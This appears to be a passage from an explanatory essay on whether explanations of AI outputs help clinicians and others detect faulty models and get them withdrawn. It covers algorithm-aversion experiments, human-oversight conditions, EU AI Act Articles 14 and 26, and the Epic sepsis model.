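None of these participants had discovered a fault. The model made the errors any forecaster makes when predicting something uncertain, and people who rejected it had misjudged which option was better. Stopping use is therefore not enough to show that users understood a system's weaknesses. A researcher would also have to check that they abandoned a faulty model more often than a sound one.

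Participants could also stop using the model unusually easily, since they needed nobody's permission and could use their own judgment instead. People were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, though this compares results from separate studies. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. If so, doctors might be more willing than hospital managers to give up a diagnostic model, whether or not it is faulty.

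### Explanations that excuse an error

An explanation can also keep people using a system they would otherwise have abandoned. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason made them trust the aid and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

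By giving the mistakes a known cause, the explanation probably made them look like exceptions rather than signs that the aid was broken. This is useful if the aid is good, because it prevents the overreaction that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. But a hospital could also keep doctors using the biased pneumonia model by telling them that unusual bone density sometimes causes errors. The doctors would know the true cause of the errors but not how often they happened.

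Cabrera and colleagues' behaviour descriptions also increased reliance, but they told people how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of case. Someone who knows only why the AI makes errors doesn't have that information to help them decide when to rely on it.

Whether people stop using a faulty system can also depend on whether they think it can improve. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that err partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. Telling people about an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the avoidance. Reich and colleagues say the assumption is often wrong, but it is correct for a hospital model that will keep misreading the same tag until somebody retrains it. A doctor would be right to trust such a model less because of this, and a general message that AI learns from its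 mistakes would mislead her.

Giving people some control can also keep them using an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is useful when the model is sound, but being able to correct individual scores might make doctors more willing to tolerate a faulty one, so an override button could delay its withdrawal. This is a guess, because the studies concerned imperfect algorithms, not ones with a hidden fault.

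### What experiments measure instead

Very few experiments on explanations measure whether people stop using the system. Participants usually work through a fixed set of cases and get the AI's advice on each one. They can reject all of the advice, but they can't choose to stop receiving it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study, for example, could not ask to assess the remaining patients without the model's scores.

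Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied predictive policing, where some people object to the system itself. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople chose where to send patrols, with advice from a simulated system. In each of eight rounds, they picked one of several places on a map, saw the system's choice, and made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one in text, pictures, or both. The system was wrong in half the rounds.

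No form of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust. Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust than the other officers, but the four conditions had only 12 officers in total, and laypeople showed no such effect. The researchers also had to decide for themselves which places counted as correct, because nobody can know where every crime would have happened.

One officer wrote that using AI in predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong" because nobody can train a system to do police work. This officer had presumably rejected the whole system, but the main measures covered only choices in individual rounds and levels of trust. An officer who would never use the system could still choose the same place as it did in several rounds, based on their own notes, and those choices would be counted as following its advice.

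Overrides are a weak proxy for withdrawal. One doctor may override the pneumonia model every day without ever concluding that it has a fault. Another who knows about the hospital tag may rarely override the model because its scores are mostly right.

Adebayo and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend deploying a model, which is at least a judgment about the whole system. But the participants didn't have to find a replacement, argue with a manager or explain why they had paid for the model. They were also judging a system that nobody depended on yet. A hospital that has already reduced its staff because of a model has more to lose by switching it off.

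Surveys about giving up a technology have a similar weakness. Du and He (2026), in *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English*, asked 746 Chinese university students whether they intended to stop, reduce or avoid using AI tools for learning English. Dissatisfaction and frustration both predicted this intention, frustration more strongly. That comparison is doubtful because the published questionnaire lists the same sentence about feeling frustrated under both headings. More importantly, the students answered only once, so the survey can't show how many later stopped.

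Researchers could test directly whether explanations help people stop using a faulty model by adding explanations to the design that Dietvorst and colleagues used. Participants would work with either a sound model or a copy with a planted fault, with or without explanations, and then decide whether to keep using it for all the remaining cases. If explanations work, they will lead more participants to stop using the faulty model, but no more to stop using the sound one. Participants should also be able to stop using the model for just one kind of case, since that is often the best response.

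### A doctor whose hospital requires the model

In these experiments, participants were free to choose, but a doctor often isn't. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of a system she supervises. They propose four conditions, all of them necessary:

- Causal power: she can change the system or its effects.
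- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make her morally responsible for reducing the risk. They equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

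Suppose the doctor distrusts the pneumonia model after seeing the tag in a dozen heat maps, but her hospital requires every doctor to use it. She has some causal power, because she can disregard a score and treat the patient as she thinks best, but she can't stop the model from scoring her colleagues' patients. If the hospital uses low scores to send people home before a doctor sees them, she has no power over those cases.

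Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. An online form for reporting faults is a pseudo-option if nobody reads the reports. They accept that being able to disregard an output and report problems to the supplier can be enough in some settings, such as with a tool that assesses university applications. For the doctor, this would be enough only if someone with the power to switch off the model received her report and acted on it.

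Her epistemic access is partial. She knows from the heat maps what the model uses, but she would need the hospital's records to find out how many patients this harms. Of the four conditions, epistemic access is the one that explanations are meant to improve.

A doctor's self-control can fail at the end of a night shift, when she may accept a score she would have questioned in the morning. Having to write a report each time she overrides the model may also affect her intentions, so that she avoids overriding it when she can't easily justify her doubts. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can have this effect, although it can also make people more careful. They also describe a conflict between using a system to make decisions and overseeing it, which a doctor faces when she has to clear a waiting room and look for faults at the same time.

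The doctor is responsible for her own decisions and for reporting what she has seen, but on this account she isn't responsible for the model's continued use if she can't affect it. The hospital's managers are responsible for its continued use once they know about the problem, because they can switch the model off. Better explanations on the doctor's screen would not change this.

The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues say that many of their suggestions about what helps or hinders oversight still need empirical research. The proposal is also vague about how much power and knowledge is "sufficient", which the researchers defend because different systems need different amounts. The conditions still help identify why oversight fails. For example, if the doctor lacks the authority to stop the model, training her to read heat maps won't give her that authority.

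### Overrides, stop buttons and suspension in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The company that supplies a system is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce Article 14, whose fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to do:

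| Item | What the person must be able to do | What it means for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | She should be able to learn where the model fails and notice when something changes |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | She should know that she may accept scores without thinking |
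| (c) | Interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available | She should know what a score and a heat map mean |
| (d) | Decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She should be able to reject a score |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure | She should be able to halt the model |

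These items apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all of them in full. They also cover only the people the deployer has assigned to oversight. If the hospital gives that job to someone in its IT department, the doctor may not have a stop button.

Sterz and colleagues connect items (a) and (c) with epistemic access, and (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control. They criticise the list for mixing a specific device, the stop button, with vague demands such as understanding a system's limitations. The list also covers the system's output but not its input, which a person may need to understand just as well. For example, someone who reads a score correctly can still miss a tag in the corner of the image.

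Item (d) covers overrides, and item (e), which covers halting a system, comes closer to withdrawal. But Article 14 doesn't specify who decides whether to restart the system, so the doctor could stop the model at night and find it running again the next morning.

Article 26 puts further duties on the deployer. Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

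Once a fault is known, the duty to suspend matters most because it applies to the organisation that can withdraw the system. The doctor can't order a suspension herself, but she can use the model's explanations as evidence too. A report with a dozen heat maps and a list of the affected patients could give the hospital a reason to suspend the model. It is still unclear how much evidence a hospital needs before it must act.

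These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

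### Testing whether oversight works

An inspector could check these requirements with a list. Langer and colleagues give some possible items, such as whether the person has received adequate training, whether somebody has made her aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. A hospital could tick all three even if none of its doctors would ever notice a fault or press the button.

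The alternative is to test oversight by experiment. The people responsible for oversight would monitor the system for a set time, and researchers would record whether these overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden. Researchers could also compare several kinds of explanation to find out which supports oversight best.

One solution Langer and colleagues mention is to use experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. They do not recommend replacing every checklist with an experiment. Experiments require time and experts in human behaviour, and a result from one hospital may not apply to another. Someone would also have to decide when to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. For some risks, such as unfairness, people disagree about what counts as a correct decision.

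The cost is a serious objection to testing every small change, but even a modest experiment could expose a complete failure to report faults. Suppose 20 doctors each use a copy of the pneumonia model with a planted fault, and none reports it. The hospital could then be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar doctors would report that fault under the same conditions. It would have good reason not to rely on its doctors to find such faults, regardless of the checklist.

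A test of whether a faulty model is withdrawn would have to continue after a doctor reports the fault. Researchers would record who receives the report, how long that person takes to answer, and whether use of the model stops. Many of the delays may occur at this stage, and no experiment on heat maps would detect them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company that sells electronic health record systems, supplied hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because it was raising false alerts after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. The hospital already had a committee that governed its clinical AI and had the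 authority to withdraw the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the university also tested the model, comparing its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. The model's AUC was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

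To find this, the researchers needed thousands of records, a definition of sepsis to check the scores against, and time, but not explanations of individual scores. A doctor on a ward would have seen many false alarms but could hardly have counted the sepsis patients for whom the system raised no alert.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, and the new version relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they may learn little from a high score based on such an order. A clinician who understood this could have spotted the problem in a list of the model's inputs, but she could not have learned from the list how many patients the model missed.
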